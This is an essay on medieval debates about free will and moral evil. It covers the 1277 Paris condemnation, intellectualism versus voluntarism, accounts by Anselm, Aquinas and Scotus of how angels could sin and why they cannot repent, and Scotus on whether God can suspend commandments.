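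Aquinas is harder to separate from article 173, which says that the rational soul is capable of opposites only because it knows opposites. He held a similar view, that reason is the cause of freedom. He also says in the *Summa* that Socrates was partly right to think nobody sins while they have knowledge, provided they know about the particular act they are choosing. So Aquinas rejected the necessity that Tempier condemned, but kept much of the will's dependence on reason that seemed to lead to it.

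Some historians believe that Tempier also opened a separate inquiry into Aquinas in March 1277, and that the papal court ordered him to stop later that year. Wippel and Hans Thijssen doubt that this inquiry took place. Pope John XXII made Aquinas a saint in 1323. As Maier describes in *Der Widerruf der «Articuli Parisienses» (1277) im Jahr 1325* ("The Revocation of the Paris Articles"), a later bishop of Paris, Stephen Bourret, formally withdrew the condemnation on 14 February 1325, but only as far as it concerned Aquinas's teaching. He left the articles open to discussion.

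### No malice without error

Tempier's action against Giles of Rome is better documented. In the same month, he censured 51 propositions from Giles's lectures on the *Sentences*, and Giles's career at Paris stopped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giles of Rome*, the case came up again in 1285. Giles retracted only some of what he had said and was allowed to teach. The masters of theology now accepted, among other propositions, that there is no malice in the will unless there is error, or at least some ignorance, in reason.

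This is nearly the same claim as article 130, "If reason is right, the will is right," which is logically equivalent to "if the will is not right, reason is not right." If right reason means reason free from error and ignorance, the Paris masters had accepted a claim that the bishop still threatened to punish with excommunication.

They could do this because the proposition doesn't specify whether the error or the bad will comes first. For an intellectualist, the error explains the bad choice. Marie's brother cheats a customer because, at that moment, he overrates the money or fails to think of the harm. Henry of Ghent accepted that error accompanies a bad will but held that the will causes the error. The brother first wants the money more than he should, and his will then clouds his judgement. Bonnie Kent's survey *Evil in Later Medieval Philosophy* names Giles and Henry among the central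 figures in the arguments about the psychology of evil that followed the condemnation. Those arguments were hardest to settle for the fallen angels, who had neither passions nor bad habits to mislead them.

### Henry of Ghent and Godfrey of Fontaines on control

Hoffmann identifies two worries behind the theologians' resistance to intellectualism. The first is that people don't seem to control what strikes them as worth choosing, so if their choices follow from that, they don't control their choices either. The second is that sins are voluntary but nobody miscalculates on purpose, so explaining every sin as a miscalculation would make sins accidents.

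An intellectualist can answer that people influence how things seem to them. Someone who drinks every evening trains himself to find drink attractive, and is responsible for the result. This is plausible for settled habits, but he chose his first drink before he had the habit. If that choice also followed from how things seemed to him, the same doubt about his responsibility applies to it.

Henry solved this by putting the will in charge. He compared the intellect to a servant who carries a lamp in front of his master. The master needs the light to see where he is going, but he decides where to go. Henry thought no one could will something wholly unknown, so the intellect is necessary. But once the intellect has shown a greater and a lesser good, the will can choose the lesser. He defended this in a disputation at the end of 1276, a few months before he sat on Tempier's commission.

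Godfrey of Fontaines, who taught theology at Paris from 1285, thought a will like Henry's was impossible. Cold water can become hot, but it can't heat itself, because whatever makes it hot must already have the heat that the water lacks. Godfrey held that every change works this way, so a will that is not yet willing anything can't make itself will. Something else must move it, and that can only be the object as the intellect understands it. In the 1290s he also openly criticised the condemnation, arguing that some of its articles contradicted one another and kept students from learning what was useful in Aquinas.

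Godfrey's other argument is easier to accept without Aristotle's theory of change. If Henry is right that the same will could go either way, then two Maries could have the same knowledge, desires, character and judgement that accepting is best, and yet one could accept and the other refuse. Nothing about them before the choice would explain the difference. Godfrey concluded that the choice would then be a matter of chance, and that chance gives a person no more control than necessity does.

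A voluntarist can answer that chance, in Aristotle's sense, is a result that nobody aimed at, such as running into a debtor at the market. Neither Marie's choice was chance in this sense. The first accepted for the salary and the second refused for her father's sake, but neither reason made the choice inevitable. Aquinas accepted choices of this kind in God, as his comparison with the builder and the identical stones shows. An intellectualist who agrees with him about this can't dismiss every such choice as chance.

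Still, identical stones are an easy case for the voluntarist, because nobody expects a reason for choosing between equally good options. The second Marie, however, had judged that accepting was best and then refused. Her love for her father doesn't explain the refusal, because she had already taken it into account. Godfrey's objection is strongest in cases like hers, which are the ones voluntarists most wanted to allow. Even so, Hoffmann finds that all the medieval thinkers he studies, including the intellectualists, hold or implicitly concede that knowledge can't fully explain a free choice. If he is right, the intellectualists' explanation also has a gap, though it is smaller and comes earlier, in what a person attends to.

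### Scotus on the power to will otherwise

Scotus agreed with Henry that the will moves itself, and gave a more exact account of this power. He divided active powers into two kinds. A natural power does all it can whenever the conditions are right and nothing prevents it, as fire burns dry wood. A free power can act, refrain from acting, or do the opposite under the same conditions. Scotus held that only the will is free. He classed the intellect as a natural power, because anyone who understands a proof can't help seeing that its conclusion is true.

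Scotus reversed the usual reading of Aristotle, who had said that rational powers differ from others because they can produce opposites. A doctor's knowledge of medicine, for example, covers both curing and poisoning. Scotus argued that this knowledge doesn't determine which one the doctor does. By itself, it would produce either both results at once, which is impossible, or neither. He concluded that the will must decide, and that it is therefore the rational power in the full sense. Scotus thus agreed with Tempier in rejecting article 173.

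Scotus also thought Aquinas had described the wrong kind of freedom. Aquinas's Marie can accept now and refuse next week, after she has thought about her father again. Scotus held that this shows only that her will can change, and that to be free she must be able to refuse at the very moment she accepts. Historians call this synchronic contingency.

It may sound like a contradiction. Let A stand for "Marie accepts at noon", and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". Two claims are easy to confuse:

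- ◇(A and not-A): it is possible that Marie both accepts and doesn't accept at noon.
- A and ◇(not-A): Marie accepts at noon, and it is possible that she doesn't accept at noon.

The first is false, and Scotus never defended it. The second means that an alternative exists for the same moment, not that both alternatives come true together. To show why freedom requires such an alternative, Scotus imagined a will that exists for a single instant and freely wills something. It could not have chosen otherwise earlier and cannot change later, so if it is free, it must be able to will the opposite in that instant. An intellectualist can deny that such a will would be free, but would then have to explain why freedom should depend on how long a will lasts.

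On this view, the will can accept or disregard the intellect's judgement in any free choice. Even someone thinking of perfect happiness can refrain from willing it, although Scotus doubted that anyone could reject happiness or want misery for its own sake. Ockham thought a person could reject it. When asked why a will chose one thing and not the other, Scotus answered that the only cause is that it is a will, just as the only cause of heat's heating is that it is heat. Godfrey would object that this leaves his question unanswered, and Scotus would reply that the question assumes the will is a natural power, for which there must always be a further cause.

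### Why voluntarism prevailed

Voluntarism became the dominant view in the fourteenth century. In *Medieval Zeal and Modern Blame*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Pasnau (2025) asks why. The condemnation made it dangerous to speak against voluntarism at Paris, but this doesn't explain why the view succeeded elsewhere, or why Tempier included the will at all. Pasnau also finds the view hard to believe, since it gives human beings a power, found nowhere else in nature, to start things. He suggests that it caught on because people needed it to justify their anger at wrongdoers.

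Ancient philosophers had mostly discouraged this anger. Socrates told his jurors that if he had done wrong he should be instructed rather than punished, which is close to the second half of article 158. Boethius, in the sixth century, wrote that the wicked are sick in mind and deserve pity. The Franciscan Peter John Olivi, who seems to have written on the question within months of the condemnation, argued the opposite. He listed seven pairs of attitudes that people take towards each other, such as zeal and mercy, friendship and hostility, and gratitude and ingratitude. Nobody is properly indignant with an animal, he said, because indignation involves a sense that the offender could have avoided the act. If nobody could have avoided anything, all such attitudes would rest on a falsehood. But they make people better, and Olivi thought people could not improve by following a great falsehood.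 Without freedom, he wrote, human beings would be mere "intellectual beasts."

Pasnau's other example is John Buridan, the most influential philosopher at Paris in the second quarter of the fourteenth century. Buridan found the arguments for determinism very strong and admitted that he couldn't answer them all. He still wanted to believe that the will can do opposite things in exactly the same circumstances, because otherwise nobody would deserve praise or blame.

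Pasnau thinks Olivi made the wrong choice. He argues that responsibility is compatible with determinism and only the fierceness of our blame is not, so it would be better to moderate the blame than to believe in an undetermined will. He would treat wrongdoing more like illiteracy, as a failing that society should help people overcome. His explanation is convincing for Olivi and Buridan, because both argue openly from morality, but less so for the period as a whole. Pasnau mentions in a note that Aquinas also defended anger aimed at retribution, so a medieval theologian could approve of zealous blame and still be an intellectualist.

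The wish to blame also can't explain why Scotus gave God the same power to will otherwise, since no theologian wanted to blame God. His reason concerned creation. He and Aquinas both believed that God could have willed a different world. Since God doesn't change, he can't will one thing now and the opposite later, so the alternative must have been open to him in the same act of willing this world.

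## How an angel could choose wrongly

Marie, the nurse with the job offer, could be misled by tiredness, bad information, or a habit of thinking about money. To find out whether understanding alone settles a choice, the scholastics needed an example without these handicaps, and they found one in the angels of Christian doctrine. They thought of angels as minds without bodies, which understand far more than humans do and have no hunger or fear to distract them. When the angels first chose, they also had no past in which to pick up bad habits, yet some of them chose evil.

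Hoffmann compares an angel's first choice to the thought experiments of modern philosophers, because only intellect and will could have contributed to it. Theologians relied on revelation for the fact that some angels had sinned, but whether such a sin was possible was a philosophical question, and a reader who doesn't believe in angels can still follow the arguments about it. Angels were also a significant subject at the time. More than a sixth of the articles that Tempier condemned in 1277 concern angels or "intelligences", the philosophers' name for minds of this kind.

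Most later theologians took the story from Lombard's *Sentences*. God made the angels together with the physical universe and placed them in its highest heaven. For a short time all of them were good, but their happiness was incomplete because they did not yet see God directly. Then they made their first free choice. Those who held to God received a grace that made them unable to sin. The others sinned by pride and envy, and became permanently unable to will well. Lucifer, the highest of them, sinned first. Lombard followed earlier writers in reading a passage of Isaiah to mean that Lucifer wanted to be God's equal.

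### Why Aristotle's account does not fit

Aristotle held that everyone who does wrong is in some sense ignorant of the good. A man who has resolved to keep his temper may still hit his brother, because anger stops him from using what he knows. A miser, perhaps badly brought up, has hoarded money for so long that stinginess seems sensible to him. In both cases, something keeps the person from seeing clearly what is worth doing.

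Neither explanation works for Lucifer. He had none of the passions that cloud human judgement, and he could not have had a bad habit before his first sin, because bad habits come from earlier bad acts. Aristotle never had to explain a first bad act, because he thought that the world had no beginning and that evil had always been in it. He also thought that people become vicious gradually, whereas Lucifer became vicious through a single choice. Hoffmann adds that Aristotle, who believed that minds without matter are eternal and cannot change, would have found the hypothesis absurd.

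Wood (2016), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If Lucifer's desires determined his choice, God seems responsible, since God had just given him all his desires. If they didn't determine it, the choice looks like an accident that happened to him. Godfrey of Fontaines raised the second problem against Henry of Ghent's view of human choice. The first problem is worse for an angel than for a human, because there are no parents, companions or earlier choices to share the responsibility with God.

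Augustine had tried to stop the enquiry earlier by arguing that an evil will has no cause that produces it, because it is a failure and not a thing. Koszkało (2020), in *Free Will and Moral Evil*, quotes his comparison of the search for such a cause to trying to see darkness or hear silence. Augustine did say that creatures are able to fail because God made them out of nothing. But God made the loyal angels out of nothing too, so this cannot explain why only some angels fell. On Wood's reading, Augustine explains the difference by saying that God gave the gift of persevering in the good to some angels but not the rest. That explains the fall, but it puts the responsibility back on God.

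### Anselm's two motives

In *De casu diaboli* ("On the Fall of the Devil"), a dialogue between a teacher and a student, Anselm agrees with Augustine that the devil lacked perseverance because God did not give it to him, but denies that God withheld it. Wood compares this to John offering Tom a horse. If Tom refuses it, John has not given him a horse, but the reason lies with Tom. God offered perseverance to every angel, and the devil gave it up for something he preferred.

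To explain this preference, Anselm imagines God making an angel one piece at a time. At first the angel has the power to will but no inclination to will anything. As Barnwell explains in *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?*, Anselm holds that nobody wills without a motive, so this angel would never will. God then adds a desire for happiness, and the angel wills as much happiness as it can get, whether or not it ought to have it. Anselm concludes that this angel is neither just nor unjust, because it is only following the one motive God gave it. An angel that wanted only justice would always will the right thing, but it would deserve no credit, because it could will nothing else.

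An angel can therefore be just only if it has both motives. Anselm later called them the affection for advantage and the affection for justice. Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, treats them as largely equivalent to egoistic and moral motivation. God wants the angels to be happy, so there is nothing wrong with the affection for advantage. A just angel lets its concern for what is right limit the happiness it pursues.

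The two affections also had to conflict over something, or the angels would have had no choice to make. Anselm doesn't say what it was. It was a real good that would have benefited any angel that had it, but the angels knew they ought not to take it. God later gave it to those who had held back.

Anselm adds that the angels must not have known that God would punish them. If they had known, their affection for advantage would also have led them to obey, and obeying would have had nothing to do with caring about justice. He says they had reason to think themselves safe, because God had never punished anyone, seemed unlikely to condemn his own creatures, and had already settled how many would live with him for ever. Anselm's devil therefore knows that he is doing wrong but doesn't know that God will punish him for it. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams called this "planned ignorance".

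The student still wants to know why the devil chose advantage when other angels, with the same two affections, did not. Anselm answers that the devil willed it only because he willed it. Nothing else pushed or attracted his will, which was "its own efficient cause".

This answers the dilemma better than it seems to. The devil acted on a motive of his own, so his choice was no accident. God didn't determine it either, because God had also given him a motive for refusing. The only thing left unexplained is why he acted on one motive rather than the other. Katherin Rogers, who has written a book on Anselm's theory of freedom, accepts this as a mystery but points out that this doesn't make it logically impossible.

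Wood thinks much more is missing. Suppose a benefactor lets someone choose between a fortune and jumping out of a twentieth-storey window, and the person jumps. Being told that he was free to jump, or that he wanted to jump more, wouldn't explain to us how jumping could have seemed sensible to him. Wood calls this the "harder problem" of the fall, and tries to solve it with the economists' theory of consumer preference, which represents how much of one good a person would give up for another. Barnwell argues in reply that the solution fails.

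Planned ignorance weakens the comparison, because the man at the window knows that he will hit the ground, while the devil had reason to think that nothing would happen to him. But the devil also knew that he was disobeying the source of every good he had, and Anselm never explains what could have seemed worth the disobedience.

### Aquinas's carpenter

Aquinas has more difficulty than Anselm in explaining how an angel could choose wrongly, because he ties the will more closely to what the intellect presents as good. He states the resulting objection himself in *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, part of the *Summa*. The objection is that no one desires anything unless it is good or seems good. An angel that has not yet sinned makes no errors, so only what is truly good seems good to it. It can therefore desire only what is truly good, and no one sins by doing that.

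He replies that there are two ways to sin. One is to choose something bad, as an adulterer does. The adulterer may know that adultery is wrong, but passion or habit makes this particular act seem good to him now. This kind of sin always involves error or ignorance, so the angels could not have committed it. The other way is to choose something good but in the wrong way, without regard to the rule that governs it, as when a person prays but ignores the order the Church has laid down for prayer.

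According to Aquinas, the good thing the devil wanted was his own happiness. He can't have wanted to be God's equal, because he knew this was impossible. Even if it had been possible, he would have had to become a different kind of being, and he would then have ceased to exist. Aquinas remarks that for the same reason no ass wants to be a horse. Instead, the devil wanted to reach complete happiness by his own natural power, when God meant him to receive it as a gift. Aquinas notes that this fits Anselm's view that the devil sought what he would have had if he had stood firm. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) was less confident. In Penner's translation, he calls the devil's exact desire "most uncertain", since neither revelation nor reason settles it.

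Aquinas says that a sin of this second kind doesn't require ignorance, only a failure to consider what one ought to consider. Pasnau's *On Fallen Angels* quotes an earlier version of the idea from Aquinas's commentary on the *Sentences*, that a thing may be right to choose under one condition but wrong once all the relevant conditions are considered. Aquinas thinks even an angel can fail in this way, because angels don't think of everything they know at every moment.

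In *De malo*, Aquinas explains where the fault comes in. A carpenter who wants to cut a plank straight has to use a measure. If the cut is crooked because he didn't use it, the fault is his. But he does nothing wrong by not having the measure in his hand, since no carpenter holds one all day. He goes wrong when he starts cutting without it. For the angel, the corresponding steps are these:

1. It knows the rule that happiness must come from God, but is not thinking about it. So far there is no fault.
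2. It considers its own perfection and judges, correctly, that this is good.
3. It chooses this as its complete happiness without bringing the rule to bear. This is the sin.

The angel can sin without first judging anything falsely. Aquinas says that we need not look beyond the freedom of the will, which can act or not act, to explain why the angel did not consider the rule.

Aquinas also tries to avoid making God responsible for the angels' sin. Angels don't need time to deliberate, so they could have chosen in the instant of their creation. But what a thing does as it comes into existence is due to its maker, just as a leg deformed from birth limps from the start. A sin in the first instant would therefore have been God's doing, so Aquinas concludes that the angels must have sinned later. Pasnau reports that Aquinas had earlier preferred the view that they sinned at the moment of their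 creation. The *Summa*'s account better protects God from blame, but only if the will can add something of its own after the first instant. If everything in the angel's second instant followed from how God had made it, the sin would still be God's doing.

The failure to consider the rule may not explain the fall, because the failure itself needs explaining. Suppose a driver pulls out without looking in her mirror. She did nothing wrong by not looking while she was parked, but she is at fault for pulling out because she knew she had to look first. If she had that thought in mind as she pulled out, she broke the rule knowingly, and Aquinas's account does not fit her case. If she didn't, we need to know why. If she chose not to think about it, that choice needs an explanation too. If it slipped her mind, it is unclear why we should blame her any more than someone who forgets a birthday.

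We often blame people for forgetting, so the last possibility has some plausibility. We blame them because they would have remembered if they had cared enough. That reason can apply to the driver, who may have become careless over the years, but not to an angel that God has just made to care as much as it should.

Wood raises a further objection against the contemporary philosopher Scott MacDonald, whose account of the first sin is close to Aquinas's. MacDonald thinks that the angels failed to attend to their belief that God is the highest good, and that this failure needs no explanation because it is not an action. His example is a man who goes for coffee with a colleague without attending to the fact that he has agreed to take his children to the park. Wood finds this believable when little is at stake. But if a regular visitor to the Louvre tried to steal the *Mona Lisa*, nobody would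 accept that he had merely failed to attend to the guards and to the wrongness of theft.

The objection is a little weaker against Aquinas. His angel overlooks only the fact that complete happiness has to be a gift, not God's goodness as a whole, and it attends instead to something magnificent. Even so, an angel understands things at a glance, without reasoning step by step, and the better its intellect, the harder it is to see how it could miss a point that bears so directly on its choice. I don't think this is fatal to Aquinas's account, which does explain how a creature that wants only good things can still choose badly. But it doesn't explain why one angel considered the rule and another didn't. Aquinas falls back on the freedom of the will to account for that difference, as Anselm did.

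### Scotus on an angel with one affection

Scotus took up Anselm's half-made angel in the *Ordinatio*, the revised version of his Oxford lectures on the *Sentences*. This angel has an intellect and the affection for advantage, but no affection for justice. Scotus says it could not help wanting its own advantage as strongly as possible. Its will would depend on its intellect as completely as an animal's appetite depends on its senses. Nobody could blame it for wanting too much, because it would have no way to hold back.

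Scotus means this as a criticism of Aquinas, who defines the will as an intellectual appetite. Scotus thinks a will that was only an intellectual appetite would be the will of this blameless angel. A Thomist can object that the intellect presents justice as good too, so an intellectual appetite needn't be selfish. But Scotus could reply that such an appetite would pursue justice as part of its own fulfilment, and with no more choice than the angel has.

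The affection for justice gives the will the power to restrain itself. Scotus says that the will, so far as it is free, "can hold itself back" (translated in Schumacher 2024, *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition*). It can decline to follow its inclination towards happiness, or follow it less intensely. Since it can moderate this inclination, it ought to. Scotus lists several ways it can fail, such as wanting happiness too intensely, too soon, or without having earned it.

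Scotus held that the devil fell in stages. According to *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.2*, Moral Apologetics' summary of the philosopher's book, Scotus distinguished loving God for God's own sake from loving union with God, and both from loving the satisfaction that union brings. Lucifer began with love of union, which is good in itself, and came to love it excessively as an advantage to himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Scotus lists the sins in order as excessive self-love, an excessive desire for happiness, and the rejection of God.

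Scotus can explain the angel's wrong choice without any lapse of attention. Koszkało reports that Scotus takes intellect and will to be two partial causes that together produce an act of willing, and thinks the act can be defective because of the will alone, with no earlier defect in the intellect. Similarly, two people carrying a table can drop it because one of them lets go, however firmly the other holds on. Scotus therefore does not have to explain, as Aquinas did, why the angel overlooked the rule. But he still faces Wood's harder problem in its plainest form, because his angel can be fully aware of the rule and break it anyway.

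Scotus credits the two affections to Anselm, but he changed them substantially. For Anselm, they are two inclinations that God gives to the will, and an angel can lose one of them. In the *Reportatio*, a student's record of Scotus's later lectures at Paris, Scotus says that they are not distinct from the will at all. The affection for advantage is the will considered as an intellectual appetite, and the affection for justice is the same will considered as free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Scotus kept only Anselm's names for the affections. Schumacher traces Scotus's version to Alexander of Hales and John of La Rochelle, two Franciscans who taught at Paris in the 1230s and 1240s. They had credited a similar theory to the Greek theologian John of Damascus, and she argues that it matched his views no better than Scotus's theory matched Anselm's.

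### Why God cannot fall

If an angel can understand so much and still choose badly, then God's perfect knowledge might not guarantee that God chooses well. Aquinas answers with another example of a craftsman, an engraver who can spoil his work because his hand is supposed to follow a line and might miss it. If his hand determined where the line should go, he could never engrave wrongly. God's will is like a hand that determines the line, because no higher rule governs it, while every creature's will is supposed to follow God's.

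This makes God different from the angel in kind, not only in how much each knows. It also seems to conflict with Aquinas's claim that God's will is right because wisdom directs it. The doctrine of divine simplicity removes the conflict, because it holds that God's will and God's wisdom are the same thing. Without it, the comparison would suggest that whatever God willed would be right simply because God willed it, a view Aquinas calls blasphemous when he discusses justice.

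Aquinas thinks one kind of knowledge makes sin impossible for creatures. The loyal angels now see God's essence, which is goodness itself, and he holds that someone who sees it can no more turn away from it than anyone else can stop wanting what is good. The angels who fell had superb understanding but lacked this vision, which would have kept them loyal. So their fall does not show that a mind can see the highest good directly and still reject it, which helps the intellectualist. Scotus holds that even this vision does not bind the will, and that the blessed never sin because God keeps them from it.

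In God's case, Scotus relies on Anselm's claim that the ability to sin is no part of freedom. Koszkało explains that Scotus regards freedom as a perfection, which God has without limit. Creatures have it in a limited form, and only that form includes the ability to sin. But Scotus admits that we don't know what the limiting feature is. Phrases such as "made from nothing" only point towards it. So he can say that God's will lacks whatever makes an angel's will fallible, but he can't say what that feature is.

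### Clear-eyed evildoing

Hoffmann uses the term "clear-eyed evildoing" for doing evil while fully aware that it is evil and will harm oneself. Most of the thinkers he studies, who wrote between the 1220s and the early 1320s, do not think this is possible. They believe something goes wrong with a person's understanding whenever he sins, though they disagree about whether the failure comes before the bad choice or results from it.

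Anselm's devil does not meet the definition either. He knows that he is acting unjustly, but planned ignorance keeps him from seeing the harm. Aquinas's devil is not considering the rule when he breaks it. Scotus comes closest to allowing clear-eyed evildoing. If the will can fail without an earlier failure of the intellect, a creature could see everything that counts against a choice and still make it.

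Yet Hoffmann found that all these thinkers conceded that knowledge can't fully explain a free choice, because if it did, the angel would not have controlled what it chose. Most of them therefore held that a bad choice always involves some failure of understanding, but that this failure never fully explains the choice.

Later Thomists thought that Scotus had loosened the connection between judgement and choice too far. *The Angelic Will*, a modern account of the dispute from their side, argues that if nobody can will a thing without first knowing it as good, then nobody can prefer a thing without judging, here and now, that it is better. They say that freedom without such a judgement would be mere impulse.

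The first part of this is the guise of the good. The second part doesn't follow from it, and the dieter who eats the cake against his better judgement is a counterexample. The Thomists can fairly say that such a choice is harder to understand. We can see what attracted the dieter to the cake and the devil to his own happiness, but it is much less clear why either preferred it to something he judged better.

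### Why the fallen angels cannot repent

In Lombard's story Lucifer never repents, though one might expect a mind as good as his to see its mistake very quickly. Each theory of the fall needs a further explanation of why he never repents.

Anselm's devil lost the affection for justice as a punishment for his sin. Like the half-made angel, he now has only the affection for advantage, so he can no longer want what is right for its own sake. He might still obey God, but only to get something out of it. Nobody can make amends for him, either. Anselm argues in *Cur Deus Homo* that human beings owed God more than they could ever give, so only someone both divine and human could make amends for the human family. Angels do not descend from a common ancestor, so no "God-angel" could do the same for them.

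Barnwell points out that this explains why the devil cannot be forgiven, but not why God gave him only one chance to choose when so much depended on it. He argues that the best, and perhaps only, answer available to Anselm requires a kind of free will that conflicts with the undetermined choice Anselm used to explain the fall.

In the next question of the *Summa*, Aquinas looks for the answer in how angels think. He says that human reason moves from one consideration to another and can reach either of two opposite conclusions, so a human will can take back what it has chosen. An angel grasps things all at once and permanently, as we grasp that a whole is greater than its part, and its will holds to its choice just as firmly. An angel can therefore choose either way, but it cannot change its choice afterwards. The same explanation applies to the loyal angels, who will never fall. Aquinas quotes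 John of Damascus, who said that the fall is to angels what death is to human beings.

This is hard to reconcile with the carpenter example. If the angel sinned because it was not considering a rule it knew, we would expect it to consider the rule later and regret what it had done. Aquinas has to say that the angel's first choice fixes what it treats as its final end, and that it considers everything afterwards in light of that end. But a mind that never revises its view is admirable only if it has taken everything into account, and Aquinas himself holds that the devil's mind had not.

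Medieval theologians could still call the demons free in a broad sense. As Hoffmann describes it, an act is free in this sense if it comes from the agent's own intellect and will without outside force, even if the agent could not have done otherwise. Most of these theologians thought that blame also requires the ability to do otherwise, so the demons' guilt had to rest on their first choice.

Scotus rejects Aquinas's explanation because he denies that any way of knowing, however perfect, can fix a will in place. He can't use Anselm's either, because if the affection for justice is simply the will's own freedom, the devil cannot have lost it without losing his will. Scotus appeals to grace instead. A fallen angel can still will many things, but it needs grace to will in a way that would earn its return to God, and God has decided not to give it that grace. Scotus thinks God could have decided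 to give it.

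## Can God suspend a commandment? Abraham and Isaac

Scotus thinks God chose how to treat the fallen angels and could have chosen differently. He takes a similar view of most of the Ten Commandments, which raises question (a) again, whether moral truth is prior to God's will. The Bible seemed to offer evidence on this, because in several stories God orders what the commandments forbid.

In Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and an angel stops him only after he has picked up the knife. In Exodus, God has the Israelites ask their Egyptian neighbours for silver and gold, which they keep when they leave the country. In the book of Hosea, God orders the prophet to marry Gomer, a prostitute, and have "children of fornication" with her. These orders appear to conflict with the commandments against killing, stealing and adultery.

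Most medieval theologians, as *Duns Scotus Decalogue or Trilogue* (2011) explains, taught that the Ten Commandments summarise natural law, the moral precepts that people can know by reason without revelation. They also taught that natural law never changes. The story of Isaac therefore left them with three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commandment not to kill belongs to natural law.
- Nobody, not even God, can suspend natural law.
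- God suspended the commandment not to kill for Abraham.

Aquinas denies that God suspended the commandment against killing. Scotus thinks God did suspend it, and denies that the commandment belongs to natural law in the strict sense.

### Aquinas on what makes a killing murder

Aquinas derives natural law from the principle that people should do and pursue good and avoid evil. On his view, as Kwasniewski explains in *William of Ockham and the Metaphysical Roots of Natural Law*, human beings are naturally inclined to certain goods, such as staying alive, bringing up children and living peaceably with others, and reason forbids what would destroy them. "One must not kill", for example, follows from "one should do harm to no man". Aquinas thinks that everyone can see at once by reason that killing and stealing are wrong, but that God revealed these precepts anyway because passion and bad habits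 cloud people's judgement.

In the eighth article on the moral precepts of the Old Law in the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether anyone can grant a dispensation from the Ten Commandments, releasing a person from them. He says that a lawgiver may grant one when following a law to the letter would defeat its purpose. But the commandments about other people, he argues, state the purpose itself, which is that everyone should receive what they are due and suffer nothing undue. An exception to that would be unjust, so not even God can make one.

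Aquinas therefore has to explain God's order to Abraham in another way. Here, and in an earlier reply on whether natural law can change, he argues that God's authority changes what kind of act it is. Murder is the killing of someone who is not due to die, but God imposes death on everyone, innocent or guilty, and may appoint Abraham to carry it out. Theft is taking something against its owner's will, but everything belongs to God, who gave the Egyptians' goods to the Israelites. Adultery is sex with another person's spouse, but God, who instituted marriage, gave Gomer to Hosea.

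For example, a woman who drives off in her neighbour's car has stolen it, unless he gave her the keys. With his permission there is no theft, so the law against theft isn't suspended. Circumstances can also matter more than permission. Aquinas says that people should normally return property when its owner asks for it, but not a weapon that the owner wants for a crime.

This solution works well for the Egyptian gold, if God owns everything. It is harder to accept for Isaac, because the permission to kill Isaac doesn't come from Isaac. Aquinas has to say that Isaac's life belongs to God so completely that Isaac has no claim to keep it when God wants it back. The ban on murder then never changes, but which killings count as murder depends on what God decides. A critic could say that Aquinas has kept the wording of the commandment but given up much of its content. Aquinas's best reply is that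 God's decisions always follow God's wisdom, so God would never authorise a killing without good reason.

### Scotus's test for natural law

In Distinction 37 of the third book of the *Ordinatio*, Scotus asks whether all ten commandments belong to the law of nature. He first sets out a view he will reject, that what God commands is "not good merely because it is commanded, but commanded because it is good". This is very close to Socrates' question in the *Euthyphro*. Richard Cross identifies the opponent as Aquinas in a paper in Peking University's *Freedom and Responsibility in Medieval Thought* (2012).

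Scotus thinks that Aquinas's solution evades the problem. He argues that to dispense from a precept is either to revoke it or to clarify what it meant all along, not to leave it in force while letting someone break it. Clarification may be enough if the circumstances are unusual, so Scotus asks whether, in ordinary circumstances, God could forbid a killing to one man and allow it to another with everything else the same. He thinks so, and holds that only God's command made Abraham's case different.

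A Thomist can answer that the command is itself a difference, since it makes the killing due. To get further, Scotus needs an independent reason for thinking that the commandment could change. He finds one in his definition of natural law. In the strict sense, natural law contains only practical principles that are true by the meaning of their terms, together with whatever follows from them necessarily. God can't make such a principle false, just as God can't make a part greater than its whole. The test gives different results for two precepts:

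| Step | "Do not hate God" | "Do not kill" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the precept true by its terms? | Yes. "God" means the being most worthy of love, in whom nothing deserves hatred, so "it is right to hate God" is a contradiction. | No. "This man may kill that one" may be false, but it is not a contradiction. |
| If not, does it follow necessarily from a precept that is? | The question does not arise. | No. People could love God and reach union with him even if he had not forbidden killing. |
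| Can God dispense from it? | No | Yes |

Most of the disagreement is about whether "do not kill" follows from the duty to love God. Scotus considers the objection that perfect love isn't jealous, so anyone who loves God must want other people to love God too, and he gives three replies. Perhaps the strict precept is only not to hate God, which implies nothing about one's neighbours. Even if the precept is to love God, it need not include wanting everyone to love him, since God doesn't will that the damned love him. And even if it does include this, a person can want his neighbour to love God and also want his neighbour's bodily life to end.

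The last reply is unpleasant but logically sound. It refutes an opponent who tries to derive the ban on killing from the love of God. But Aquinas derived it from what is good for human beings, so Scotus also needs a reason for starting from a different principle. Cross suggests that Scotus wanted the precepts of natural law to bind everyone, including God, and that the only thing God is obliged to love is God's own goodness. A Thomist who regards natural law as a law for creatures doesn't have to accept this requirement, and without it the test is much less persuasive.

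The test also excludes part of what the commandments say about God. In a passage translated in *Scotus on Sabbath* (2007), Scotus says that the duty to worship on one day rather than another is not strictly natural law. He then wonders whether even "worship God at some time" belongs to it. If people have no duty to worship at any definite time, it is hard to see how they could have a duty to worship at an indefinite one. But if God could release people from worship altogether, someone might live a whole life without being obliged to love God, which Scotus thinks improbable. He leaves the matter in doubt. Thomas Williams, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Scotus, concludes that only prohibitions remain: not to hate God, worship other gods, or treat God with irreverence. Ockham later questioned even the prohibition on hating God.

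The commandments about other people belong to natural law only in a looser sense. Scotus calls them highly "consonant" with the strict principles, and illustrates this with private property. Peace doesn't logically require private property, because people could live peacefully and hold everything in common. But people are weak, take better care of their own things than of shared ones, and tend to quarrel over what they share, so private property suits a peaceful community very well.

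### How God's will makes a law

If "do not kill" could have been false, something must explain why it is true. Scotus gives the same explanation for all contingent truths, which are truths that could have been otherwise. For a law against killing, it goes like this:

1. God's intellect presents "killing is forbidden" and its opposite to God's will. It understands both perfectly, but as neutral, since neither is true yet.
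2. God's will accepts one of them, which makes that one true and the other false.
3. God's intellect then knows the accepted one as true.

God doesn't go through these steps one after another in time. They show only what explains what.

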